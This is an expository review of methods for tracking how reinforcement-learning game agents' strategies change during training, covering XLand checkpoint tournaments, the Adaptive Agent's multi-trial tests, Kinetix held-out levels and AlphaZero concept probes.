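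A clip can also be misplaced because it is too short. *Play Style Identification Using Low-Level Representations of Play Traces in MicroRTS* (2025) grouped games played by programs in a simple real-time strategy game. Some games by mayari, one of the strongest programs, were grouped with those of programs that move at random. In these games, one of mayari's workers had disrupted another's path, so the second seemed to wander back and forth. Mayari corrected this, but only after the stretch of play the researchers had selected. Similarly, a plan that takes a minute to carry out appears in the Capture the Flag data only as a series of two-second clips, each of which may look familiar. The fingerprint counts the clips but ignores their order.

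The 56 features, which people chose in advance, also limit what the groups can capture. They distinguish corridors from empty rooms and bases, but not one corridor from another. Two professional game testers spent six hours playing against the agents on a single complex map. They studied the agents' preferred routes, drew maps and coordinated to avoid those routes, and then won consistently. When the map changed with every game, they won only 25% of the time. The agents' habit of taking certain routes decided the games on the single map, but it would barely register in the groups.

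Some clustering methods allow clips that fit no cluster. *Divergent Paths* (2026), another study of language-model agents, uses an algorithm that looks for dense regions in the data and leaves isolated steps unassigned, and then collects those steps in one additional group. A researcher could use this method on checkpoints to see whether the outlier group grows, but the group would mix unrelated new strategies with each other and with ordinary accidents.

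A rare behavior can go unnoticed even when it gets its own group. In the example from *Semantic Feature Analysis*, the program divided an agent's answers into five groups, one with 58 members, one with 37, and three with one each. The researchers treated the three single-member groups as negligible. That may have been right, but a new strategy would also look like a single-member group when it first appeared.

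### Following groups across checkpoints

Omidshafiei and colleagues applied their clustering method to the published hide-and-seek policies and to 50 training runs of a small coordination game. In this game, two agents can each enter region A or region B. Both receive a reward if at least one of them is in A and neither stays outside the regions, so three combinations earn the same reward. The researchers recorded games at regular intervals during training, and the method found three main groups of joint behavior, one for each combination. In one run, the agents settled on one combination, while in another they switched back and forth between two because one agent repeatedly changed its preference. This was an easy case because there were only two regions and the agents' positions directly showed their behavior.

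Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, observed an abrupt change in a richer game, though they detected it with measures chosen by hand. Their agents must survive in ForageWorld, a large simulated landscape with food, water and predators. The reward at each step is 0.5 if health, food, drink and energy are all above half of their maximum, and 0.2 less for each that is below. Early in training, the agents mostly stayed near their starting point. After about 20,000 iterations, they simultaneously began to travel farther, make tools much more often and balance food against water more strategically. According to the researchers, reward curves show these transitions only partially.

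This is good evidence that strategy can change abruptly in a complex game, but the method is closer to the object counts in hide-and-seek than to the groups in Capture the Flag. The study also groups the agents' movements, but it does not use those groups to track the change across checkpoints.

Any method that groups behavior across training has to choose which checkpoints define the groups. Jaderberg and colleagues pooled clips from different stages of training, so late behaviors could shape the groups too, but the groups are available only once those stages have been recorded. *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026), which studies language models learning to solve problems, instead defines strategies from the model's solutions before reinforcement learning. It merges similar strategies by hand and measures every later checkpoint against that fixed set. The measure therefore doesn't change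 along with the model, but it has no group for a strategy that first appears during training.

Omidshafiei and colleagues propose, as future work, fitting the groups once and then saving only the games that diverge from every group. This rule could flag a new strategy during training without anyone having described it beforehand.

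## XLand: hand-authored tasks and thirteen checkpoints

The hide-and-seek and Capture the Flag agents each trained on a single game, so researchers could look for a sequence of strategies in that game. In XLand, a 3D simulation from DeepMind, an agent trains on hundreds of thousands of different games, and a strategy that works in one may be useless in the next. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) tracked such agents with two sets of tests, one generated by a program and one written by hand. They also saved thirteen checkpoints of the final agent and had them play one another.

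### Worlds, games and co-players

An XLand task combines a world, a game and one or two co-players. The world is a small landscape of floors at different heights, connected by ramps, with movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs. Each player carries one of two gadgets. The freeze gadget holds an object in place for five seconds. The tagging gadget removes an object or a player for three seconds, which then reappears where it started.

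Each player's goal is a logical formula built from relations that are either true or false at any moment. A relation can state that something is near something else, on a certain floor, in a player's view or held by a player. A goal can require several relations at once, and it can offer alternatives, called options. For example, a player might have to hold the purple sphere while standing near the yellow one, or else see its opponent. A player earns one point for every step in which at least one option is fully true. A game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, so the maximum score is 900. Hide-and-seek needs only one relation per player, since the seeker has to see its opponent and the hider has to stay out of its opponent's view.

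The agent receives a first-person picture and its own goal. It doesn't receive the other players' goals or its own reward, so it has to work out from the picture whether it has succeeded.

During training, a program generates tasks and discards those too easy or too hard for the agent at that point. Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents, and each generation after the first began by imitating the best agent of the one before. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), a post about the study, reports that the final generation trained on about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. The researchers kept both sets of tests out of training.

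### Why one test set was not enough

The generated test set has 11,746 tasks. They come from 1,678 combinations of a world and a game, each paired in turn with seven co-players, which range from one that never moves to several trained agents. The program spread the games evenly over levels of competition and over numbers of options and relations.

Returns on these tasks are hard to compare, since a perfect player might earn 850 points in one game and 40 in another. Stooke and colleagues therefore divided the agent's return on each task, against the least favorable mix of co-players, by the best result that a pool of already trained agents could achieve. They then recorded the 0th to 50th percentiles of these scores, which gives 51 numbers per agent. One agent counts as better than another only if it is at least as good at every percentile and better at at least one.

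Suppose agent A scores 100% on 40 of 100 games and 0% on the other 60, while agent B scores 30% on all of them. A has the higher average, 40% against 30%, but B counts as the better agent because its scores from the 0th to the 50th percentile are all 30%, while A's are all zero. Stooke and colleagues wanted this result because they were looking for broad ability.

The percentiles did show one large change in behavior. For the first two generations, the researchers rewarded the agent for alternately making its goal true and false, which encouraged it to explore. By the end of the second generation, the agent earned at least some reward in 91% of the test games, but its score at the 10th percentile was only 23%. The final agent, trained on the ordinary reward, reached 82% at the 10th percentile and 112% at the median. Scores above 100% are possible because the pool of comparison agents stays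 fixed. The researchers had caused this change themselves, so they did not need the percentiles to discover it.

The generated set is broad, but results on it are hard to interpret. The final agent earned no reward in about 5% of the games, and the reason wasn't clear from the numbers alone. After looking at these games, Stooke and colleagues concluded that a human couldn't have solved them either. Most required the agent to make a co-player hold an object or stand on a certain floor, and one was impossible because of a bug in the physics simulation.

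The 42 hand-authored tasks are easier to interpret than the generated ones because designers built each around a recognizable challenge. Many contain situations that the generator would rarely or never produce. The set includes Capture the Flag, King of the Hill, and a version of rock-paper-scissors played by holding colored spheres. In two tasks about object permanence, the agent sees a yellow cube on one side and a black cube on the other, then must choose a path that hides both from view.

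The final agent's average return on these tasks was 585. Since no policy can earn more than 900, this is at least 65% of the best possible result. The average combines very different results. In Stay Where You Spawn, the agent earns points for staying in its starting position, so an agent that never moved could earn 900 there and add 21 to its overall average. The final agent never earned anything on six of the 42 tasks. If these count as zeros, it averaged about 683 on the other 36.

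### The fourth and fifth generations compared

Stooke and colleagues watched the final agents of the fourth and fifth generations play some of the hand-authored tasks and described the differences.

| Task | Fourth generation | Fifth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Capture the Flag | Reaches the opponent's cube, but often can't find its way home or loses time when the opponent tags it | Usually brings the cube home |
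| King of the Hill | Defends the top, but sometimes gets stuck in a loop on the way up | Reaches the top more reliably and defends it |
| Hide-and-seek, hiding | Moves somewhat randomly, with abrupt turns | Moves away from the seeker, often to the far side of a raised platform |
| Hide-and-seek, seeking | Finds the hider, then stands still | Stays right next to the hider |
| Rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that wants the yellow sphere | Picks up a sphere at random | Takes the yellow sphere from the opponent |
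| Stop Rolling | Lifts the sphere and lets it drop | Throws the sphere up the slope and blocks it with its body |

In Capture the Flag and King of the Hill, the fourth- and fifth-generation agents follow the same plan, and the fifth carries it out more reliably, so a higher score describes the progress fairly. In Stop Rolling, the plan changes. The agent has to keep a sphere from touching the floor at the bottom of a slope, and it earns nothing while holding the sphere. The fourth-generation agent earns points only in the brief moments when the sphere is falling. The fifth-generation agent often traps the sphere on the slope between its body and a wall, then earns points for the rest of the game without moving.

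A hypothetical example shows that the score cannot distinguish these methods. The game runs at 7.5 steps per second. If an agent drops the sphere every two seconds and it falls for half a second each time, the sphere is in the air for 30 seconds over two minutes, which is worth 225 points. If the agent learns to drop it every second, it earns 450 points with the same method. An agent that takes a full minute to trap the sphere and then keeps it there also earns 450 points. A rise from 225 to 450 could therefore mean that the agent became faster at its old method or replaced it.

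Recording the longest unbroken run of rewarded steps would separate these two cases, since the dropping agent would have runs of about four steps and the trapping agent one of 450. It would be easy to add, because every XLand task calculates reward at each step. But it would not always identify the agent's method. Two of the three versions of Stop Rolling give the agent a tagging gadget, which makes the sphere vanish for three seconds and reappear at the top of the slope. An agent that tagged the sphere every time before it reached the bottom might also produce one long run.

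The rock-paper-scissors task shows a related problem. Purple beats yellow in this game, so the obvious response to an opponent that wants the yellow sphere is to pick up the purple one. Neither agent specifically went for it. The fifth-generation agent took the yellow sphere and held on to it while the opponent tried to get it back. This works, but someone who saw only the score might conclude that the agent had learned which color beats which.

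These descriptions come from people watching games and use words such as "often" and "sometimes" instead of counts. They compare the ends of two training runs, so they cannot show when a method changed. DeepMind also published bar charts of scores on six hand-authored tasks, including tool use, hide-and-seek and the yellow-sphere task, after 1, 38 and 152 billion steps of the final generation's training. These charts are the study's closest equivalent to a probe-by-checkpoint table. The agent's scores on these tasks improved along with its percentiles, but three checkpoints so far apart give little evidence of how abruptly the scores rose.

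### A tournament between thirteen checkpoints

For a finer view, Stooke and colleagues saved a checkpoint of the fifth-generation agent every 10 billion steps, thirteen in all. At 900 steps per game, each interval covers about 11 million games, or more than two days of training at the reported 50,000 steps per second. They then had every checkpoint play all thirteen, including a copy of itself, for 169 pairings.

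The agents had trained only with co-players from earlier generations, never against these checkpoints, so a change in how two checkpoints treat each other cannot come from practice against that particular opponent. Testing every pairing also avoids the weakness of self-play scores, since a researcher can keep the hider at checkpoint 1 and see how each of the thirteen seekers does against it.

In hide-and-seek, each pair of checkpoints played once in each of 1,000 worlds. Later checkpoints were better in both roles, and the researchers saw no sign that the agent had forgotten how to beat early opponents. They summarized the results with a Nash equilibrium, a mixture of checkpoints for each role such that neither side can do better by changing only its own mixture. At first, the hiders' mixture kept moving to the newest checkpoint while the seekers' stayed at checkpoint 1. Later, the hiders'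 mixture stopped moving and the seekers' advanced. The faster-improving role changed several times.

This resembles the alternating strategies in OpenAI's hide-and-seek, but these agents had not trained on hide-and-seek. Stooke and colleagues think the new abilities came from other XLand games, including some where the agent has to see another player with a different goal.

The equilibrium shows which checkpoints are hard to beat but not how they play. It can also exaggerate small differences. If seeker 5 sees the best hider for 300 steps on average and seeker 6 sees it for 301, the equilibrium can move entirely to seeker 6, just as it would if seeker 6 had found a method that kept the hider in view for 600 steps. A new method that worked only as well as the old one might not move it at all. Someone would have to watch games from before and after each switch to find out whether the switches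 correspond to strategy phases.

**Conflict avoidance.** The researchers designed the second game to test the hypothesis that, with more training, agents might learn to avoid conflict when they have another way to reach their goal. The first agent earns points when either the purple or the yellow sphere is on the orange floor, while the second needs the yellow sphere on the grey floor. Both spheres are equally far away and all the target floors are visible from the start, so the only intended reason to choose purple is to avoid a contest over yellow. Each pair played 1,000 games, all in a single world.

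When an agent played a copy of itself, later checkpoints chose the conflict-free sphere more often, but their scores stayed about the same, so the return did not reveal the change in behavior. As elsewhere in self-play, the agent may have improved even though its score was stable. The earliest checkpoint, which did not avoid conflict, scored less and less against later ones, so the later checkpoints were tougher opponents. An agent that keeps its score against a tougher opponent is probably playing better, although the improvement could have come from fetching spheres faster rather than from avoiding conflict.

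The result is weaker evidence of conflict avoidance. The agents do not see each other's goals, so an agent that deliberately avoids a contest would have to infer from the other's movements which sphere it wants. An agent that had developed a preference for purple objects, or for one side of this room, would produce the same rising curve. Swapping the colors and positions could test this.

The researchers also built the game to measure a behavior they already expected. If they had tested dozens of such guesses, some would probably have seemed correct by chance.

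**Chicken.** The third game is based on a well-known dilemma in game theory, in which each player can cooperate or try to dominate. The payoffs, with the agent's first, are:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Agent dominates | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Stooke and colleagues translated this into XLand goals involving a yellow pyramid. An agent's cooperative option requires its co-player to see the pyramid. Its two dominating options require the agent to see the pyramid while the co-player does not. All three options also include conditions on other objects. Two players cannot both dominate, because each would have to see the pyramid while the other did not. The payoff of 2 is the number of dominating options. Dominating therefore gives an agent more ways to score, but a step still earns at most one point.

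Each pair played once in each of 1,000 worlds. As training went on, the agent cooperated more with a copy of itself and dominated more against the earliest checkpoints. The researchers suggest that cooperation requires two capable players, so it is harder with a weak partner.

In a simpler version of this explanation, the agent just looks for the pyramid and keeps it in view, without choosing between cooperating and dominating. A skilled partner will find the pyramid too, so both players see it and the cooperative options can be satisfied. A weak partner wanders off, and the same behavior then satisfies the conditions for dominating. The curves would then mainly measure how well both players navigate. The researchers could check this by placing the pyramid where the agent can easily block its partner's view and seeing whether it does.

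### A ramp, and two explanations for it

Stooke and colleagues also examined single episodes. In one, the agent has to get near a purple pyramid on a higher floor, but no ramp leads there. The agent could not have met this situation in training, because the generator always connects the accessible areas. It first moves around the raised block, then starts throwing objects around. After about five seconds, a slab lands with one end resting on the upper floor. The agent freezes the slab in place, walks up it and reaches the pyramid.

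The researchers suggest that the agent may have thrown the objects to look for a ramp hidden under them, or that it may have learned a general habit of stirring things up when it does not know what to do. Under either explanation, the agent did not plan from the beginning to build a ramp. But it froze the slab at the right moment, which suggests that it recognized a useful position once one had appeared. DeepMind shows the same agent reaching the pyramid in several ways, and says that such behaviors "often appear to be accidental" but occur consistently.

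The two interpretations predict different behavior in other situations. An agent searching for a hidden ramp should mostly move objects large enough to cover one, and should have no reason to move them on flat ground. An agent with a habit of moving objects around should do so whenever it is stuck.

Another episode supports the second reading. In an open room with no ramps to find, the agent has to place a black and a yellow cube near a purple one without putting black and yellow near each other. The solution is a row with purple in the middle. The agent repeatedly pushes the cubes together, looks at them and rearranges them. After about 50 seconds, it reaches a correct arrangement by chance, looks at it and stops.

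The agent never receives its reward as an input, so it must have some way of recognizing success. Stooke and colleagues looked for one with a Kohonen network, which arranges complicated data on a flat map. They trained theirs, without labels, on the agent's internal activations at 180,000 moments. Each of the map's 900 units stores a pattern of activations. For every recorded activation, training moves the most similar pattern, and those of neighboring units, slightly closer to it. Moments that the agent represents in similar ways therefore end up close together on the map.

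The researchers then colored each unit by how often some property was true at the moments assigned to it, such as whether the agent was holding an object or earning reward. To decide whether the map captures a property, they used balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of true cases labeled true + share of false cases labeled false)

Always answering no scores only 50% on this measure, however rare the property is, which avoids a weakness in the test of single neurons in Capture the Flag. At an 80% threshold, the map captured whether the agent was currently earning reward but not the state of every relation in the goal, which suggests that the agent mainly tracks the option it is pursuing.

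The map therefore supports the claim that the agent can recognize success. After the agent found a way up in the ramp episode, its activity resembled that at the end of another successful episode, and the researchers describe the agent in this state as "content." But they report that in the cube episode, the agent stopped rearranging the cubes while its internal state still did not look content, so the map did not fully match the behavior.

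The map can't be used to determine which explanation of how the slab got into place is right, since the agent ends up recognizing the ramp in both. It also can't show when in training the agent learned to recognize success, because the researchers made it only from the finished agent.

### The tasks the agent never solved

The final agent failed completely on six hand-authored tasks. Two were versions of a task in which it had to lead a follower to a certain floor, and a third required herding a player toward a set of objects. Two others required building with objects, one to cross a wide gap and the other to reach a higher floor. In the sixth, the agent could see a cube but could not go straight to it.

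These failures qualify the study's main claim, that its agent earns reward in every evaluation task a human could solve. The claim is true of the generated set, from which the researchers excluded the games they judged impossible, but not of the hand-authored set, since the easier of the two tasks with a follower turned out to be learnable.

The researchers explain that the agent fails the gap tasks by falling into a chasm with no way out, which it never learned to avoid because the training worlds contained no such traps. The list of results shows some reward on a narrower gap but none on the wider one. They explain other failures by the need for several ramps in a row, which the agent did not manage even though it sometimes builds one. The list also includes a task that matches the description of the ramp episode, reaching an object on a higher floor with the help of other objects, and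 marks it as never rewarded. Either the episode comes from a different task, or an agent can succeed once on film and still be listed as never rewarded, which is another reason to report how often an agent succeeds.

The task with a follower requires a different ability, learning about another player by experiment. The agent has to bring a co-player to a certain floor, and the co-player's goal is to stay near the agent. The agent doesn't see that goal, so it could discover that it is being followed only by moving around and watching how the co-player reacts. It does not experiment with other players this way. DeepMind's next XLand agent, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, was trained specifically to explore unfamiliar tasks and use what it finds.

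The training program may have contributed to these gaps. It accepts a task only if the agent does better than a randomly acting player in trial games. An agent that has never led a co-player anywhere scores zero on tasks that require leading one, as the random player usually does. Such tasks are then unlikely to enter training, so the agent has little chance to learn the skill.

A score of zero also hides partial progress. An agent that walks straight into the chasm scores the same as one that stops at the edge, drags a slab over and places it slightly short of where it needs to be. If an agent moved from the first behavior to the second between two checkpoints, its score on this task would not change.

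### What fine-tuning adds to a failed probe

Stooke and colleagues continued training the final agent on some of the hand-authored tasks, one at a time, for 100 million steps each. Each run took about 30 minutes and was 1% as long as the interval between two of the thirteen checkpoints. They also trained a new agent from scratch on the same tasks for the same number of steps. The results below are average scores as a share of the 900-point maximum.

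| Agent | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch for 100 million steps | 9% |
| Final agent without further training | 39% |
| Final agent after 100 million more steps | 77% |

The 39% is well below the 65% on the complete set, so the selected tasks were harder for the agent than average. The researchers also report an average improvement of 340% from fine-tuning, although 77% is only about twice 39%. The 340% is probably the average of each task's percentage gain, where a task that goes from 10 points to 200 counts as a 1,900% gain. The shares of the maximum are easier to interpret.

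Fine-tuning is especially informative when the original result was zero. On the easier task with a follower, the agent had never earned reward. After 30 minutes of further training, it reliably led its co-player to the target floor. It could already walk to a chosen floor and keep another player in view, so it probably hadn't discovered that the other player would follow it. An agent that couldn't find the floor would also have scored zero, so the original probe alone couldn't show why the agent failed.

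This conclusion depends on the comparison with an agent trained from scratch, because any agent might be able to learn an easy task in half an hour. Most of the selected tasks were not easy in this sense, since the agent trained from scratch never earned any reward on them. The head start could still come from very general abilities, such as moving around without getting stuck. Finding out which earlier experience helped would require comparing agents with different training histories.

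A failure to improve would be harder to interpret than a success, because an agent can learn from reward only if it sometimes earns some. In 100 million steps, an agent plays about 111,000 games. If it succeeds by accident once in 10,000 games, it will have about eleven successes to learn from, but if it succeeds once in a million, it will probably have none, even if it has most of the necessary skills. In the gap tasks, an agent that always falls into the chasm might never earn any reward.

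This test avoids a problem with the transfer tests in OpenAI's hide-and-seek study, which required replacing the network's last layer. A new XLand task gives the agent another goal in a format it was trained on, so the agent can start with everything it has learned about turning observations into actions. This may partly explain why the XLand agent showed a large advantage over an untrained network, while the hide-and-seek agent showed a slight one. The XLand agent had also trained on a much wider range of tasks, which could explain the difference by itself.

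Stooke and colleagues fine-tuned only the final agent. Fine-tuning all thirteen checkpoints the same way would show when a task first became quick to learn, possibly long before the agent could do it without fine-tuning. For all 42 tasks, this would take 546 runs and about 273 hours at the same speed, roughly as long as five intervals between checkpoints. The runs could be done in parallel.

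## The Adaptive Agent: tasks that test learning within an episode

The Adaptive Agent (AdA), DeepMind's successor to the XLand agent, learns new tasks by experimenting. The 2023 study *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* measured both how well AdA played a new task at first and how much it improved over a few minutes of play. AdA's parameters stay frozen during these minutes, so any improvement has to come from its memory.

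### Hidden rules and repeated trials

For AdA, the researchers added production rules to XLand. A production rule has a condition, such as a yellow sphere being near a black cube, and a list of new objects. When the condition becomes true, the objects in it disappear and the new ones appear. The researchers can hide all or part of a rule, so the agent has to find out by trial which conditions produce which objects.

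An episode consists of one or more trials at the same task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The simulator resets the world after each trial, but the agent keeps its memory until the episode ends. Unlike the earlier XLand agent, AdA also receives its previous reward as an input, so it gets direct evidence that something has worked. It trained on episodes of one to six trials, and the researchers tested it on episodes of 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13.

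The score for an episode of k trials counts only the last one:

score(k) = reward in trial k / best last-trial reward of a fine-tuned agent

The researchers estimated the denominator by training AdA further on the test tasks themselves and taking its highest last-trial reward for any number of trials up to 13. Because this is only an estimate of the maximum, a score can exceed 1.

In a hand-made task called 3 Spheres Jumbled, holding one of three spheres produces the goal object, but the agent has time to reach only one sphere in each ten-second trial. In the first trial a perfect agent can only guess, so it succeeds one time in three. With two trials, its chance of success in the last one is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, and with three trials it is 1. An agent that reaches the spheres equally fast but remembers nothing stays at 1/3 however many trials it gets, so the two agents would get the same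 score on a probe with a single trial.

Since only the last trial counts, an agent could use the earlier ones purely to explore. AdA did not seem to do this. It scored the same on the first trial whether the episode had one trial or eight, although it receives the number of remaining trials as an input. The researchers say this behavior may be the best policy for these tasks, or may result from training on the reward from every trial.

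### The hand-authored suite

The researchers tested AdA on 1,000 tasks that a program generated in the same way as the training tasks, and on 58 that designers wrote by hand, 30 for one player and 28 for two. The designers chose situations that people understand intuitively and that call for different behaviors. In most of the hand-written tasks, the production rules are completely hidden.

| Task | Situation | Successful behavior |
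|---|---|---|
| Push, Don't Lift | Lifting an object destroys it | Pushing objects with the body |
| Don't Peek | The agent earns reward from the start, but destroys any object it looks at | Looking at the sky |
| Crafting Tree, Hidden Shortcut | The agent can read every rule except one | Finding the shorter route that the hidden rule allows |
| Information Asymmetry (two players) | Only one player can read the rules | Learning from the other player's actions |

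Some of the tasks form pairs that differ in one respect, which makes a low score easier to explain. Irreversible Production, for example, has a version with hidden rules and one with visible rules. If an agent does well only with visible rules, it has trouble discovering them. Another pair uses the same world, but the agent has to find a yellow cube on the right in one task and a black cube on the left in the other. With few trials, AdA did worse at finding the yellow cube. The researchers conclude that it may have come out of training with a preference for black cubes or for going left.

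The researchers kept the hand-authored tasks out of training but used AdA's results on them to choose its training settings. The suite is therefore not entirely independent of the agent, and its scores may somewhat overstate the agent's ability.

AdA improved with more trials on over 80% of the generated tasks. The largest gain came from the second trial. AdA's first-trial scores matched those of an agent trained only on single trials, so learning to adapt had not made it worse at unfamiliar tasks.

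### Wrong Pair Disappears

In this task, the agent has to hold a black cube, but the world starts without one. One of two hidden rules creates the cube when the agent meets the right condition, and the other destroys objects the agent needs to meet it. The world has drops that the agent can't climb back up, and the agent sees only part of the world at a time.

An agent that triggers the wrong rule in the first trial reaches a dead end and must wait for the reset. If it remembers what disappeared, it can try a different combination in the next trial. Once it has made the cube, it can spend the remaining trials finding a faster way. AdA showed this progression. With one or two trials, it tried combinations and found either the solution or a dead end. With more, it collected the right objects more efficiently, and with eight trials its reward in the last trial was close to that of the fine-tuned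 agent.

The curve combines two kinds of progress, finding the solution more often and carrying it out faster. In an invented example with 30-second trials, one agent makes the cube 10 seconds into half of its trials, and another makes it 20 seconds into every trial. Both hold the cube for an average of 10 seconds per trial, so they earn the same reward. The researchers could distinguish the two kinds of progress only because they had also examined the agent's paths.

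"Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space" calls AdA's exploration "hypothesis-driven", which is a stronger claim than AdA's improvement across trials supports. An agent that tried combinations at random and avoided those that had failed would also improve from trial to trial. To help distinguish the two strategies, a probe could count how often AdA repeats a mistake and test whether it tries some combinations sooner than chance would predict.

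### The comparison with people

The researchers also had 100 people play the 30 single-player tasks. Each person first completed 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and the rules of the simulation. People can't erase their memory between episodes, so each person played each task with a single trial count, from one to eight. This gave about 19 results for every combination of task and trial count.

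Both AdA and the human players improved with more trials, and AdA's median score rose at least as steeply, especially over the first few trials. This is good evidence that AdA adapts within the same few minutes as people, but weaker evidence about which is better at the tasks. Some players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the researchers also divided each group's results by that group's own maximum. This makes the slopes comparable but removes any difference in overall level. People also saw a sharper picture and had unlimited time to read the visible rules before each trial, while AdA had trained for 100 billion steps, more than a century of play, in worlds built from the same kinds of objects and rules.

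Results on individual tasks differed more than the medians. In Spacer Tool, the player has to bring two objects together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it, so the player has to push them with a third object. People solved this task and AdA did not, which the researchers attribute to the rarity of such situations in XLand. In Small Workstation, All Rules Visible, the player has to combine eight objects on a high plateau without knocking any off the edge. AdA solved this task and people did not, probably because it demands precise control. The rules are visible, so a player has little to discover, and the result reflects skill at handling objects more than learning within the episode.

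The researchers further investigated failures like the one in Spacer Tool by giving AdA a demonstration. In the first trial, a person or a fine-tuned agent controlled AdA's body while AdA received the usual pictures, and AdA played the remaining trials itself. After such a demonstration, AdA went to the yellow cube in the second trial, so the preference that had misled it was easy to overcome. In Spacer Tool, even a successful human demonstration did not help, and fine-tuning on the task had also failed, so AdA's problem there went beyond failing to think of the solution. The fine-tuned agent's failure also makes its reward a poor denominator for normalizing scores on this task. One such task has little effect on the comparison of medians, and the researchers report raw reward for individual tasks.

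### Division of labor

The two-player results come from a separate agent trained on a mixture of single-player and cooperative tasks. In Pass Over the Wall Repeatedly, a wall separates two copies of this agent, and two of the three objects they start with cannot move. The copies must pass three objects over the wall in a certain order. Their average reward rose with the number of trials, but this alone could mean that they found the solution more often, moved faster or dropped fewer objects.

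The researchers drew the players' paths as seen from above. Early in these two-player tasks, the players explored, sometimes separately and sometimes together. After finding a solution, they divided the work and coordinated their movements, which made their paths more efficient. The reward indicated improvement, and the researchers identified the division of labor from the paths.

This task can't show whether the agents would choose to divide the work, because the wall leaves them no alternative. To test that, the researchers used the 216 generated two-player tasks that a single player could solve. Two copies of AdA scored much higher on them than one copy with a randomly acting partner. The researchers take this as a sign that the copies divide the labor, but two players searching independently will also find a solution sooner than one, and a random partner may get in the way. A partner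 that stands still would be a cleaner comparison, and counting how often both players do the same job would measure division of labor more directly.

### What a version for checkpoints would need

All of these results come from finished agents. The trial curves show learning, but only over a few minutes with fixed parameters. The study also includes graphs of median scores with 1 and 13 trials during training, which compare ways of choosing training tasks. These scores are aggregates, and the study has no such graph for any single hand-authored task, so it cannot show when AdA learned to recover from a dead end or whether it learned this abruptly.

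Extending this evaluation across training would require a table indexed by task, number of trials and checkpoint. Filling it in would take little compute. The researchers repeated every combination of task and episode length 50 times, and the six episode lengths add up to 32 trials, so the 30 single-player tasks require 48,000 trials per checkpoint. Each trial lasts at most 300 steps, so 20 checkpoints would take at most 288 million steps, about 0.3% of the steps used to train AdA.

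Chance variation is a bigger problem. Even with 50 repetitions, the standard deviation of a task's average score was up to 0.06. For the noisiest tasks, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard deviation of about 0.085, so a change of 0.1 could easily be due to chance. All checkpoints would also need the same denominator. If the researchers fine-tuned each checkpoint separately, the denominator would change along with the agent.

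The slope of the trial curve can also be misleading. Suppose that at one checkpoint an agent scores 0.2 on the first trial and 0.6 after eight trials, and at a later checkpoint it scores 0.6 both times. The later agent doesn't improve within the episode, but it may have learned enough in training to solve the task immediately. The table should therefore include the scores themselves and when the agent triggers each production rule, which would distinguish finding a solution from carrying it out faster.

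For its first four billion steps, AdA learned partly by imitating a smaller agent that had already trained for 25 billion steps. Any strategy AdA copied would have appeared first in the smaller agent, so the series of checkpoints would also have to cover that agent's training.

### Kinetix: hand-made levels throughout training

Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested an agent on hand-made levels throughout its training in *Kinetix*, a two-dimensional physics simulation with levels made of circles, polygons, joints, motors and thrusters. The agent has to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching anything red. A program generates the training levels. The 74 hand-made levels, which come in three sizes, are used only for testing and include a pinball machine, a lunar lander and several walking robots. The agent sees the complete state of the level and needs no memory, so Kinetix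 tests skill at new tasks but not learning over several trials.

The researchers trained agents for 5 billion steps on each size of level and regularly measured the share of hand-made levels they solved. This share rose quickly on the small levels, more modestly on the medium ones, and slowly and unevenly on the large ones. The study also plots a separate curve for each level, which makes it one of the closest equivalents to a probe-by-checkpoint table for an agent trained on generated tasks. Most of these curves rise unsteadily, but on some levels, including Thrust-Control, the agent got worse, which can't be seen in the average. The researchers suspect that a bias in the training levels caused these declines. The curves show only whether the agent solved a level, not how.

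In Car-Ramp, we can infer much about an agent's method from its success, because the car has to drive away from its target first to gain enough speed to jump a gap. An agent trained only on this level for a billion steps never reached the target. The agent trained on generated levels succeeded about 5% of the time without any practice on this one, and reliably after a little fine-tuning. This 5% adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the average over all 74 levels, so it is visible only in the level's own curve. It also comes from a single training run, and the researchers saw this pattern on only two levels.

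### Later uses of held-out levels

Other researchers have since used the Kinetix levels differently. *Vintix II* (2026) presents a model that learns within an episode, as AdA does, and splits the hand-made levels into training and test sets. On a scale from random play (0) to expert play (1), the model scored 1.0 on a difficult robot-arm level it had not trained on and 0.0 on another, Thrustblock. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) trains an agent on twenty of the medium levels, including Thrustblock, one after another. A score on one of these levels is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which levels the agent trained on.

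Newly generated worlds avoid this problem. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent, built on Google's Gemini model, that can play several video games. The paper measures the agent's performance in two games it had not trained on, ASKA and part of a Minecraft benchmark. It also tests the agent in worlds generated by Genie 3, which could not have been in the training data, but evaluates its behavior there only qualitatively. Comparing checkpoints this way would require testing each one in the same generated worlds and scoring the results. If the worlds differed, they could account for a difference in behavior between checkpoints.

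## AlphaZero in chess: concept probes throughout training

AlphaZero's chess training has a record of when the agent learned a skill, which the tests of AdA could not provide. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, a 2021 preprint by researchers from DeepMind and Google that was published in *PNAS* in 2022, applied concept probes to checkpoints from an entire training run of a million steps and tracked the network's choice of opening moves. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, compared the play of early checkpoints.

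### How the probes work

For any position, AlphaZero's network produces two outputs. The value is its estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and the policy is a probability for each possible move. During a game, AlphaZero's search refines both. The researchers studied the network without the search to capture the intuitive side of chess rather than the calculation. The network has 20 layers, and each layer produces 256 numbers for every square of the board, or 16,384 activations per layer.

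In this study, a concept is any function that turns a position into a number. A simple one returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. The researchers took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess engine whose hand-written evaluation is a set of separate terms. These include material (the value of the pieces), mobility (how many squares the pieces attack), king safety, threats, space, and a total score. The researchers wrote another 116 concepts, most of them narrower, such as whether the player can capture the opponent's queen or whether a pawn is attacking two more valuable pieces. A program computes every concept, so nobody has to label positions.

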